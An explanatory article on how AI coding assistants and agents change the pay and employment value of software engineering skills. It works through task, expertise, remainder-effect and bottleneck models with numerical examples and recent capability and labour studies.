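# How AI coding assistance changes the value of different software engineering skills

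## What software engineers do and what a return to a skill is

Software engineering is the work of designing, building and maintaining computer programs. Software developers held about 1.4% of American jobs in 2022. Crane and Soto found in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that roughly 40% of American coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry with many contractors who write software for other businesses.

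Since 2022, software engineers have had AI coding assistants. These run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text and code from huge amounts of both. The assistants now write, test and debug much of the code that engineers used to write themselves. Researchers disagree about which of the engineers' skills lose value, which gain it, and whether a gain leads to higher pay or more jobs. Much of the disagreement arises because writing code is only one part of the job.

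### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop starts selling in Norway, and its invoices now have to show Norwegian sales tax. Somebody in accounts asks the engineers for this, but the request is too vague to program. An engineer has to find out, for example, whether the tax applies to delivery charges and what happens when a customer returns something they bought before the change. This takes some knowledge of the business and a lot of patience in conversation. The engineer writes up the answers as an issue, an entry in the project's shared task list.

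Next, the engineer chooses a design. The tax rule could sit inside the code that prints invoices, or in a separate component that the checkout page also uses. The choice matters little this week, but it will matter in two years, when the shop sells in twelve countries. Choosing well depends on knowing the existing system and having seen earlier choices go wrong.

Then the engineer writes the code, which requires fluency in the programming language and the shop's coding conventions. They work on a branch, a separate copy of the program, and save their progress in commits, small sets of related changes that anyone can undo later. They also write tests, which are short programs that run the new code on known cases, such as a 100-krone shirt, and check the results against the correct answers. Good testers are skilled at imagining what could go wrong. If a result is off by a hundredth of a krone,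 the engineer has to debug, reasoning backwards from the symptom to its cause. Here the code might be rounding the tax on each item instead of rounding the total.

Once the tests pass, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch to the main program. Colleagues read the change, ask for corrections and eventually merge it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes this sequence on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Large firms add more checks. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) lists automated tests against existing systems, a security scan and a final approval, along with rules about who may alter live systems. Reviewing takes the ability to read other people's code critically, and releasing takes judgement about risk. Maintenance follows the release, because someone has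 to repair the program, whose author may have left, when the tax rate changes or an outside component stops working.

Firms loosely divide these steps by experience. Junior engineers usually get issues that someone else has specified, and write the code, tests and small fixes. Senior engineers settle requirements, choose designs, review code, decide on releases and track down the bugs that nobody else can find. In Raymond and Dillon's sample of large firms, 72% of junior technical hires went into the most code-heavy roles before AI assistants arrived. In *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021), a study of developers' video diaries, one senior engineer said in a video that they spent 60% of their time on code review, which is far above the average.

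Estimates of how much time developers spend coding depend on how the question is asked. In *Time Warp* (2025), Microsoft developers reported spending about 12% of their week on meetings and communication, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing new systems and 5% on reviewing. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported much higher shares, with 29% for writing code, 17% for meetings, 14% for debugging and 10% for running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several such studies and attributes the differences mostly to how each one asked. Narrowly defined, coding takes 11 to 16% of developers' time, but the share passes 60% in a study that also counted debugging and cleaning up old code. The US Labor Department's task list for software developers doesn't settle the question either. It emphasizes designing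 software and meeting clients so heavily that Crane and Soto overrode it and classified developers as coders based on their self-reported duties.

### Three generations of tool

Autocomplete suggests the next lines, or a whole function, as the developer types. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) traces it to Deep TabNine in July 2019, but it spread widely with GitHub Copilot, which was generally released in June 2022. Chatbots such as ChatGPT followed within months. Developers used them to explain errors and to draft snippets, which they copied into their code by hand.

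Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, while the developer watches and approves. Tools such as AutoGPT worked the same way in 2023, but their models were too weak. The best model at that time resolved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports.

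Autonomous agents work alone. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague, and the agent works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. Demirer and colleagues call the two kinds of agent "sync" and "async", and note that the boundary is blurring because products such as Claude Code and Codex can work either way. In their model of software production, each generation has a part in the sequence, as follows.

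| Tool | Code and files | Commits and pull requests | Whole projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Speeds up the person writing code | No part | No part |
| Interactive agent | Produces work that a person checks | Speeds up the person | No part |
| Autonomous agent | Produces work, with or without a check | Produces work, with or without a check | No part |

Agents in late 2026 can do a great deal within those columns. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that at the start of the year the leading model succeeded about half the time on METR software tasks of around five hours. Its successor, released less than three months later, reached about twelve hours. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving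 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the best models were finishing tasks of about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Agents can also rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code, as *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes.

Agents do worse on messier work. In September, Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from private company codebases, in areas such as billing and tax, and the best agent resolved 38.8%. Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, had agents extend their own code through 5 to 15 dependent steps, so that an early design mistake stayed in the program. The strongest of nine models solved 18.5% of these chains, and no model solved 38 of the 69. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without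 human help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such in-house data as proof that benchmarks vastly overstate what agents do at work. There is a gap between benchmark results and performance at work, but OpenAI's March figures were 23% and 13%, so its agents' success rates are rising fast.

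Judgement is the recurring weakness of AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff found none of the designs useful, though the models' grade had risen over a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six current models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

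In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe all this as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, execute it and deliver it, and AI compresses the middle layer, execution. They argue that better models alone will not overcome the outer layers' resistance to compression. This matches the table as a description of 2026, but it is less secure as a forecast because in three years the tools went from suggesting a line of code to submitting a finished pull request.

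### Price and quantity

The return to a skill is how much more a worker earns, or how much more likely they are to be hired, for having more of it, other things equal. If two engineers have the same experience, employer and city, but one is better at finding bugs and earns $126,000 while the other earns $120,000, the return to that extra ability is 5%. Holding other things equal is hard. For example, people who design systems well have usually also worked for longer, so a raw comparison of salaries mixes the reward for design skill with the reward for experience.

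The definition covers both the price employers pay for a skill and the quantity they want, measured in jobs or hours. Price and quantity can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people test payment software and each earns $90,000. An AI agent takes over the routine tests. The remaining work is to find ways a payment could fail that nobody has listed, and only 50 of the 100 testers can do it. Employers would like 60 such people, so they bid up pay until it reaches $110,000, at which point they want only 50. Pay for testing has risen by 22%, but looking only at salaries would miss that the number of jobs has halved and the total wage bill has fallen from $9 million to $5.5 million.

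Average pay could make the same jump without anyone getting a raise. If the 50 who stayed had always earned $110,000 and the 50 who left had earned $70,000, the average would still go from $90,000 to $110,000. Economists call it a composition effect when an average changes because the people in it change.

### Why a faster worker can mean more jobs or fewer

AI substitutes for a skill when better or cheaper AI lowers demand for that skill, and complements it when such AI raises demand. Some economists use "complement" more narrowly. Crane and Soto call coding assistants "complements in production" because an assistant lets each coder finish more work in an hour, but they note that employers may still want fewer coders. Each piece of software takes fewer hours to produce with an assistant, so employment also depends on how many pieces customers buy once the price drops.

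Economists measure that response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose 100 engineers produce 100 units of software a year, and a tool doubles their speed. For simplicity, assume that pay is the only cost, that it stays fixed for now, and that competition halves the price along with the cost. With an elasticity of ε, customers buy 2^ε times as much software. Each engineer produces twice as much as before, so employers need 100 × 2^(ε−1) engineers.

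If ε is 0.5, customers buy 141 units, which 71 engineers can make. If ε is 1.5, customers buy 283 units, which take 141 engineers to make. The tool and the gain in speed are the same in both cases, but AI substitutes for engineers when ε is below 1 and complements them when it is above 1.

Those figures hold pay constant and let the number of engineers adjust. If nobody can enter or leave the trade, pay adjusts instead. With ε at 1.5, employers compete for the same 100 engineers until pay has risen by 26%. With ε at 0.5, pay has to fall by half before all 100 find work. The same shift in demand can therefore change either what a skill pays or how many people are employed to use it, depending on how easily people can acquire the skill or take it elsewhere.

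Doubling the speed of coding also less than doubles an engineer's overall speed. If coding takes 29% of the week, as it did for the 21 developers above, a tool that halves coding time saves 14.5% of working hours, and the figures of 71 and 141 engineers become 92 and 108. If coding takes 11% of the week, as at Microsoft, they become 97 and 103.

The dividing line moves if AI fills whole positions instead of speeding up the people in them. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside humans. In this simulation, unemployment still rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8, because firms expand enough to hire the AI workers and keep the people.

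No one has reliably estimated the real elasticity of demand for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) invokes the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. Cheaper development makes it worth writing programs for purposes that previously didn't justify the cost, perhaps an ordering system for a single bakery. The paper leaves open whether demand will grow enough. Crane and Soto think an elastic response is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to invent new products. Coding jobs could therefore shrink first and grow later.

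Even if the elasticity were known, it would determine only total employment. Raymond and Dillon calculate the change in a firm's demand for any group of workers as the growth in the amount of software work, plus any change in the group's share of that work, minus the group's gain in productivity (all in logarithms). The share can shift because a senior engineer with an agent may do the coding that used to go to a junior. In the earlier elastic case, employment grows from 100 engineers to 141. If juniors and seniors each did half the work before the tool came, and the juniors' share then falls to 30%, the number of juniors falls from 50 to 42 while the number of seniors rises from 50 to 99. Beginners then have a harder time getting in, even though total employment has grown by about two fifths.

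## Task models: what automating part of a job does to the value of the rest

Raymond and Dillon's formula starts from a change in each group's share of the work. Economists explain such changes with task models, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and a new technology takes over some of them. They then ask how losing those tasks affects the pay and number of people who do the rest.

### Each task goes to whoever does it most cheaply

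Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and several co-authors developed the standard task model over the past decade, and *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) states it most fully. In the model, production takes many tasks, and an employer assigns each one to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. Suppose an engineer who costs $60 an hour writes four routine functions an hour, so each costs $15. If an AI agent can write an equally good function for $3, the agent gets the task. The same engineer can design a component in five hours, for $300. If the agent spends $500 on failed attempts before producing a usable design, the engineer keeps that task.

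Automation, in this model, means that a machine becomes the cheaper performer of a task that people used to do. It pulls the pay of those people in two directions. They have fewer tasks left to spread their hours over, which lowers their wage (the displacement effect). Production also gets cheaper, so output grows, and with it the demand for every task that people still do (the productivity effect). In the simplest version, where no group of workers can do another group's tasks, the percentage change in a group's wage is

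(1/λ) × (percentage growth in total output − percentage of the group's tasks lost)

Here λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues put it between 0 and 1 because tasks are complements, so extra tests can't make up for code that nobody has written. If λ is 0.5 and software testers lose 5% of their tasks while total output grows by 1%, their pay changes by 2 × (1 − 5), a fall of 8%, while everyone else's rises by 2%. The testers' pay would rise only if output grew by more than 5%.

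Output growth depends on how much the machine saves. If an engineer costs $15 to write a function, an agent that writes it for $3 saves $12. An agent that writes it for $14.50 displaces the engineer just as completely but saves only 50 cents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so" automation, and it is the case in which the displaced group is sure to lose. Testers with too little to do will also compete for tasks that other groups perform and push down those groups' wages.

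New tasks have the opposite effect. When a technology creates work that people do best, such as connecting a new payment system to old accounting software, workers can spread their hours across more tasks, and their pay rises.

Some tools only speed people up in tasks they keep. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better hammer. With λ below 1, such a tool can lower its users' pay, because the price of what they make falls by more than their output rises. Engineers' pay halved for the same reason in the earlier example, where a tool doubled their speed and demand was inelastic. Autocomplete resembles the hammer, whereas an agent that writes the whole function automates a task. A tool that "augments" engineers will therefore not necessarily raise their pay.

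To test the model, Acemoglu and colleagues sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours per person rose by 26%. Because these are comparisons between groups, they leave out any pay increase that automation brought to all groups.

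### Why it matters which tasks go

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both spent much of 1980 on routine work that software later took over, such as recording transactions and computing prices, but their employment and pay then moved in opposite directions. By 2018, the number of accounting clerks had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, had risen from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks had grown from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43. This differs from the standard model, in which tasks move one at a time to whoever does them most cheaply, and two groups that lose the same share of their tasks should fare alike.

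Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference between accounting clerks and inventory clerks to the tasks that remained after automation. Software automated the accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping, so their remaining work was mostly problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks no longer had to do the record-keeping and calculation, which left them with counting and stocking, work that nearly anyone can do.

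Their model rests on three main assumptions. First, a worker can do every task up to their own level of expertise and none above it. Second, a job is an indivisible bundle of tasks, so a worker who can't do one of the tasks left to humans produces nothing in that job. Third, every job contains some generic tasks that need no expertise and that machines can't do, while machines take over the expert tasks in order, starting with those that need the least expertise.

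Suppose tasks are ranked by the expertise they require on a scale from 0 to 1, and a job's hardest task sits at 0.6. Only workers at 0.6 or above can enter. When machines reach 0.4, they do the easier parts of the job cheaply and each worker produces more, but the job is no easier to enter because the task at 0.6 still needs a person. Pay rises, and with it the value of the workers' expertise, until machines reach 0.6 and take over the last expert task. Only generic tasks remain, so anyone can do the job. People move in from other generic jobs, and the wage drops at once to the level those jobs pay because the work no longer requires expertise.

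Autor and Thompson also assume that machines are productive enough to be worth using, that the total stock of machines is fixed, and that demand for each occupation's output is elastic. The last assumption excludes the case in which automation lowers pay because customers don't want much more of the product. They concede that accounting clerks may fit this case, with firms needing fewer of them because each one did so much more bookkeeping.

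### Four decades of American occupations

To test this idea, Autor and Thompson measured expertise using the words in official job descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they encounter often and other people rarely do, so a task described with rare, subject-specific words such as "conduit" probably requires expertise. They scored each word by how rare it is and how narrowly it is used, averaged the scores over each task, and then averaged the task scores in each occupation. To track changes, they compared a 1977 government dictionary of jobs with its 2018 successor, using a language model to match tasks that meant the same thing in different words. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as added.

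Across 303 occupations, those whose expertise score was one standard deviation (σ) higher paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018, measured in log points. The table shows the changes over a decade that Autor and Thompson's main estimates imply for an occupation, relative to other occupations. Each row holds the other factor constant.

| Change in the occupation | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
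| Expertise of its tasks rises by 0.1σ | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of its tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

More tasks go with higher pay and more jobs, as the standard task model predicts, while tasks that require more expertise go with higher pay but fewer jobs. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in wage growth that remains after controlling for the other factors.

Such correlations could have other causes, so Autor and Thompson looked for a change that came from outside the occupations. Computers mostly took over routine tasks, which made up 66% of the tasks removed and 17% of those added. For each occupation, they calculated how the average expertise of its 1977 tasks would have changed if every routine task had disappeared. Average expertise would have fallen in 127 occupations and risen in 173. Relative wages then moved in the predicted direction in both groups,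 by about 5% per decade for each standard deviation of predicted change.

The employment half of this test is weaker. Across all occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no detectable effect on employment. A strong effect appeared only when four occupations with extreme job losses were dropped (telephone operators, office machine operators, lathe operators and textile machine operators). One reason to drop them is that the model assumes some human tasks always remain, and machines may have taken over nearly all the tasks in these four. But the decision to exclude them was made after seeing the data. The exception also matters for software, where agents might come to do nearly all of some jobs.

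Autor and Thompson found signs that both existing workers' pay and the mix of workers changed, but they could not separate the two precisely. Part of the 1.8% wage effect could therefore come from a change in who does the job.

### A routine function, automated

The same task can be the most expert part of one job and one of the least expert parts of another. Autor and Thompson's essay on AI, *Beyond Job Displacement*, gives basic coding as an example. It is specialised expertise for a junior developer but a minor part of what a senior engineer knows. To show the consequences, the example below scores four programming tasks for expertise out of 100, using numbers invented for illustration.

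| Task | Expertise | Junior's job | Senior's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests and report failures | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Write a routine function | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Review a colleague's change | 65 | No | Yes |
| Choose a design | 85 | No | Yes |

The junior's tasks average 25 and the senior's average 50. If an agent takes over the routine function, the junior's average falls to 10 because only running tests remains. The senior still has the tests, the review and the design, so the senior's average rises to 53.

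On Autor and Thompson's account, more people can now do a junior developer's job, so juniors' pay should fall relative to other occupations and their numbers should rise. Senior engineers' pay should rise and their numbers should fall.

The last of these predictions is less certain than it looks. A senior engineer always had to be able to choose a design, so automating the routine tasks disqualifies nobody. In the formal model, the number of people in such a job stays constant and falls only relative to jobs that have just become easy to enter. The data contain the average expertise of an occupation's tasks, not the expertise its hardest task requires, and *Expertise* acknowledges using the average as a stand-in for the hardest. Autor and Thompson (2026) therefore say, in lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, that employment stays flat or falls when a job loses its inexpert tasks.

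Both jobs have also lost a task, which separately affects employment and pay. By the estimates in the table of occupations, a job that loses 10% of its tasks over a decade also loses about 14% of its employment. Its employment can still grow, but only if the expertise it requires falls by about 0.28σ for every 10% of tasks lost. The number of junior jobs therefore grows only if the fall in expertise has a larger effect than the loss of tasks. Junior pay falls because both changes lower it. Senior pay could rise or fall, because requiring more expertise raises it and losing tasks lowers it.

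The senior's advantage may also be temporary. In the model, pay rises until machines can do a job's hardest task and then collapses. If agents learn to review changes and choose designs as well as seniors do, seniors will end up in the same position as the juniors in this example. Autor and Thompson describe a possible reversal in warehouse work. Inventory software simplified the work and opened it to more people, but robots may now take the simple tasks and leave fewer, more technical jobs.

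Another limitation is that the evidence compares occupations, while junior and senior developers usually belong to the same one. The 2026 slides include a small test within occupations. In 2008, 1,295 workers described their duties in their own words, and the authors scored the descriptions for expertise. Across the whole sample, each extra point of expertise went with 2.3% higher pay. Among people in the same occupation with similar education and experience, the figure was 0.55%, with weak evidence that it differed from zero.

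### The remainder effect

Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, add quality to the task model and reach a more optimistic prediction. They argue that automating some tasks makes employers willing to pay more for good work on the rest, because a mistake there spoils more output. When cash machines took over counting out money, for example, banks cared more about how well their tellers could talk to customers and sell.

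The paper tested this on American job advertisements from January 2014 to June 2019. It treated a sudden jump in the share of a firm's advertisements for software developers as a sign that the firm was automating something. It found 5,759 such jumps, most involving systems for running business processes such as orders and accounts. It compared each firm with firms that had a similar jump later. After the jump, firms asked for about 4% more skills per advertisement and offered 8.7% more pay for jobs with similar characteristics.

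The increases appeared in jobs with and without a degree requirement, and in routine work as well as most non-routine work. Firms also advertised fewer jobs that didn't require a degree, so they wanted fewer workers for these jobs but offered more to the ones they hired.

The study predates generative AI and has no direct evidence on programmers, because it used developers to detect automation and so left IT jobs out of its measures of skills and pay. Firms also decided for themselves when to automate, so a firm might have adopted new software and raised its pay for a common reason. The result did hold after controlling for sales growth, acquisitions and a change of chief executive.

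The three theories' predictions for the routine function example differ most for juniors. The junior loses half of their tasks and the senior loses a quarter, so under the standard task model juniors fall behind seniors in both pay and employment.

| | Juniors' pay | Juniors' jobs | Seniors' pay | Seniors' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task model | Falls relative to seniors' | Fall relative to seniors' | Rises relative to juniors' | Rise relative to juniors' |
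| Expertise model, before counting lost tasks | Falls | Rise | Rises | Flat or falling |
| Remainder effect | Rises for those hired | Can fall | Rises for those hired | Can rise or fall |

The first two differ most clearly on the number of junior jobs, and the hiring records of firms that adopted coding assistants provide a test.

### Objections

Expertise is hard to measure from words. Autor and Thompson point out that their score is too low for specialised work described in plain language. Among managerial occupations, for example, a higher score goes with lower pay, apparently because official descriptions of senior managers consist of phrases like "prepare plans". In the slides, singing unaccompanied scores 11.25 and monitoring aircraft movements at an airport scores 4.15. Software tasks such as "choose a design" and "review a change" would probably also score too low, because their descriptions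 use everyday words. The measure might therefore miss the tasks that are gaining value according to the model. Ranking expertise on a single ladder is also a simplification, since an excellent designer may be a poor debugger.

The set of tasks in a job also changes. Autor and Thompson treat that set as fixed, on the grounds that splitting work up is costly. Their example is travel expenses, which professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows what the money was for. Routine functions are much easier to hand over. Juniors already write most of them, so an agent that takes them over could leave the senior's job much as it was and remove the reason for hiring the junior. Employers could also redesign the junior's job, for example by having new hires check agents' code from the first week. That would raise the expertise the job requires and reverse the prediction for junior pay.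 The model can accommodate either change after the fact, but it can't predict which one employers will choose.

The most far-reaching objection is that Autor and Thompson's model gives workers a fixed level of expertise and leaves out learning. Bessen and colleagues note that many of the skills employers ask for can be learned only on the job or through specialised training. If engineers learn to review code and choose designs by writing hundreds of routine functions and seeing some of them fail, then automating those functions also removes the training for the work that remains. A junior who writes functions does useful work while learning. Once an agent writes them for $3, the employer has to pay for the training without getting that work in return, and a rival can hire the engineer away as soon as the training is complete. Senior engineers would then become scarcer over the years and their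 pay would rise, as the expertise model predicts, but for a reason the model leaves out. Alternatively, people may learn to judge code by reading and correcting what agents produce, and the supply of seniors would hold up. The data on 303 occupations and the job advertisements can't show which will happen, because they don't follow individual engineers as they learn.

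## Bottleneck models: why the slowest human step can gain value

In the expertise model, pay depends on how many people can do the tasks left in a job. In bottleneck models, the tasks also depend on each other, and the bottleneck is the step that limits total output however fast the other steps become. If an agent can write a new checkout page in ten minutes but only one engineer at the shop can tell whether it is safe to release, the shop can release only as many pages as that engineer can check. A second capable reviewer would double the output, but a faster agent would not increase it.

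### When the qualities of tasks multiply

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, describes production in which the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a single worker's job, and Imas explains the equations in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In this model, a worker splits a fixed amount of time among the tasks. The quality of each task is the worker's ability times the hours spent on it, and output is all the qualities multiplied together.

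Suppose an engineer's whole job is to write a change and review it. The engineer has one day and an ability of 1 at both tasks. Spending half a day on each gives each a quality of 0.5, so output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent then takes over the writing, at a quality of 0.6. The engineer can now review all day, which raises the quality of the review to 1 and output to 0.6. With only half a day of review, output would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so most of the gain comes from the engineer's freed time. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

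Because of it, the agent doesn't have to write as well as the engineer did. Output stays at 0.25 if the agent's quality is only 0.25, half of what the engineer managed, and anything better raises it. In a job with n equal tasks of which machines take k, output rises if the machines' quality, as a fraction of the worker's own earlier quality, exceeds

((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The threshold rises from 39% when the machine does one task in ten to 77% when it does nine, because the quality of each of its nine imperfect pieces of work is multiplied together.

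The engineer's income depends on who gets the extra output. If output sells at a fixed price and the agent costs r to rent, the engineer and the employer have 0.6 − r to divide, compared with 0.25 before. A rent of 0.1 leaves 0.5, twice as much as before. Where employers compete for people who can review, most of that should end up in pay. If plenty of others can review just as well, pay may barely move. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude only that labour income can rise under partial automation.

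The returns to particular skills change more sharply. Without an agent, an engineer who is 10% better at either writing or reviewing code produces 10% more. Once the agent writes the code, the better coder produces nothing extra. The better reviewer still produces 10% more, and that gain is over twice as large as before because output has risen from 0.25 to 0.6. An engineer who is 10% better at both tasks used to produce 21% more than an average colleague and now produces 10% more, because only the reviewing advantage still raises output. In this simple case, automation narrows the relative gap between a strong all-rounder and everyone else, but the gap may widen again. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, let workers differ in their skill at each task, and in many of the cases they study, inequality falls as the technology improves and then rises again.

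The model also undermines a common way of forecasting job losses. Many exposure scores average over an occupation's tasks, so this engineer's job would score 50%, which could be read as a forecast that half the engineers will lose their jobs. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, but whether they do depends on how much more customers buy. Each engineer now produces 2.4 times as much, so if customers wanted no more than before, 42 engineers could do the work of 100, a bigger loss than the score implies. On the same assumptions as in the earlier example of a tool that doubled engineers' speed, employers need 65 engineers for every 100 they had before if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and 155 if it is 1.5. The score overstates the loss as long as the elasticity is above about 0.2.

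### One check for several steps

An agent that finishes one step can often go straight on to the next. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a person either does each step by hand or has an agent do it and checks the result. If the agent does several neighbouring steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the person checks only the last step. An attempt succeeds only if every step in the chain does, and the person keeps prompting and checking until an attempt succeeds.

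The paper gives a numerical example with three steps. The table presents them as software work, with times in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One prompt and check | Agent's success rate | Expected human time with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the feature | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Fit it into an old module | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write the tests | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the agent the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the agent does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. About three in four attempts fail, but each takes only four minutes.

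So a skill can lose value even when people are better at it than the agent. A person fits code into the old module in about half the time it takes to get it from the agent, but the agent still does it, because stopping the chain there would take longer overall. Telling the agent what to do and checking its work become more valuable. An engineer who could do both in two minutes instead of four would save 2.2 minutes when the agent writes only the tests, but 7.8 minutes on the chain.

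Checkers may not earn more, however. In the long-run version of the model, a job's wage is proportional to the total skill its tasks require, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. If that takes less skill than writing the feature, the employer can hire someone cheaper. The model also assumes that the final check catches every failure and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. In practice, a flaw in the old module might pass every test and surface a month later, and a two-thousand-line pull request usually takes longer to review than a short one. Both problems make good checking harder, and so probably better paid, than in the model.

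Chains can also remove hand-offs between colleagues. Suppose design takes two hours and 3 units of skill, and testing takes four hours and 1 unit. One person doing both costs (3 + 1) × (2 + 4) = 24, because the employer pays for the full set of skills the whole time. Two specialists cost 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, plus 3 for each hour the designer spends explaining the work to the tester. Splitting the job is cheaper unless the explanation takes more than four hours and forty minutes. If an agent cuts testing to half an hour, one person costs 10 and two cost 6.5 plus the explaining, so merging the jobs is cheaper once the explanation takes more than 70 minutes. But AI could also shorten the explanation, which favours specialists, and Demirer and colleagues call the overall effect on the breadth of jobs ambiguous. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that AI can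 redraw jobs without automating anything, just by reducing the context lost between people. He also finds that redrawing jobs can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task.

Some evidence supports the chaining mechanism. Demirer and Horton's team combined task lists with Anthropic's records of what people use AI for. AI did steps in consecutive runs far more often than would be expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring ones. Official job descriptions don't give the order of tasks, so the team had a language model supply it, but AI's steps clustered the same way in a separate set of business processes ordered by practitioners. The data don't cover what checkers earn.

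### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

Unlike Demirer and Horton's model, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) focuses on how much each person knows. It builds on work by Luis Garicano. In the model, people face problems of varying difficulty and solve those their knowledge covers. When stuck, they can ask someone who knows more, but helping takes that person's time. Firms therefore form hierarchies in which less knowledgeable "workers" handle routine problems and more knowledgeable "solvers" handle the exceptions. A junior engineer who implements issues and asks a senior about the unusual ones fits this description well.

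Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all equally knowledgeable, and assume computing power is plentiful compared with human time. If the agents can work alone and know about as much as the workers do, the best solvers switch to supporting agents, which do routine work cheaply and in any quantity. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with the agents and must get help from less capable solvers. The most knowledgeable gain, and the better routine workers move up into solving problems.

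If the agents know as much as human solvers, the least knowledgeable workers also gain, because they can ask a cheap agent their hard questions. The weaker human solvers move down to routine work.

AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. It is also cheaper than AI that can work alone, because it has no other use. The most knowledgeable workers do worse than they would with autonomous AI, because advice-only AI does none of their routine work and competes with the advice they give. A rule limiting AI to advice would therefore reduce inequality, but it would also reduce total output.

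Autocomplete and chatbots are close to the advice-only case, and autonomous agents are close to the other case. If the model is right, the early tools should have helped juniors catch up, and the later ones should help seniors pull ahead. Its weak point is that Ide and Talamàs have to place an agent at one level on a single scale of knowledge. An agent in 2026 knows more programming languages than any senior engineer but still makes poor design decisions, so it is a solver for some problems and a worker for others.

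### The argument that engineers will stay

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bottlenecks of this kind will keep AI from replacing software engineers. They name three: deciding and specifying what to build, checking the result and taking responsibility for it, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do either. Their main evidence is the GitHub study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which agents raised lines of code eightfold but releases by only 30%. They reason that if AI has already sped up coding that much, an instant and perfect coding agent would change little.

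They expect people to keep making the decisions, because a decision that every firm can delegate gives none of them an advantage. Competition then shifts to harder decisions, and they see no limit to this because software keeps getting more complex. They cite Fred Brooks's 40-year-old essay *No Silver Bullet*, which argued that better tools remove only the difficulties that come from tools, while working out what a program should do is hard in itself. They think today's agents are too unreliable for critical code to ship unchecked, and that even if agents became reliable, law and professional norms could keep people accountable. The engineer would supervise agents much as a crane operator supervises the machine that does the lifting. They also expect cheaper software to find many more buyers, so they think demand for engineers may well grow.

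This argument supports the survival of the occupation better than it supports the value of any particular skill. If the valuable decisions keep moving to higher levels, each kind of decision loses its value once AI can make it. An engineer who is good at turning vague requests into clear specifications gains little if the valuable decision becomes which products to build and someone else makes it. The argument from accountability has a similar gap. A law can require a person to sign for a release, but it doesn't fix how many people sign or what they earn. The work could need fewer people, just as one crane operator replaced many labourers.

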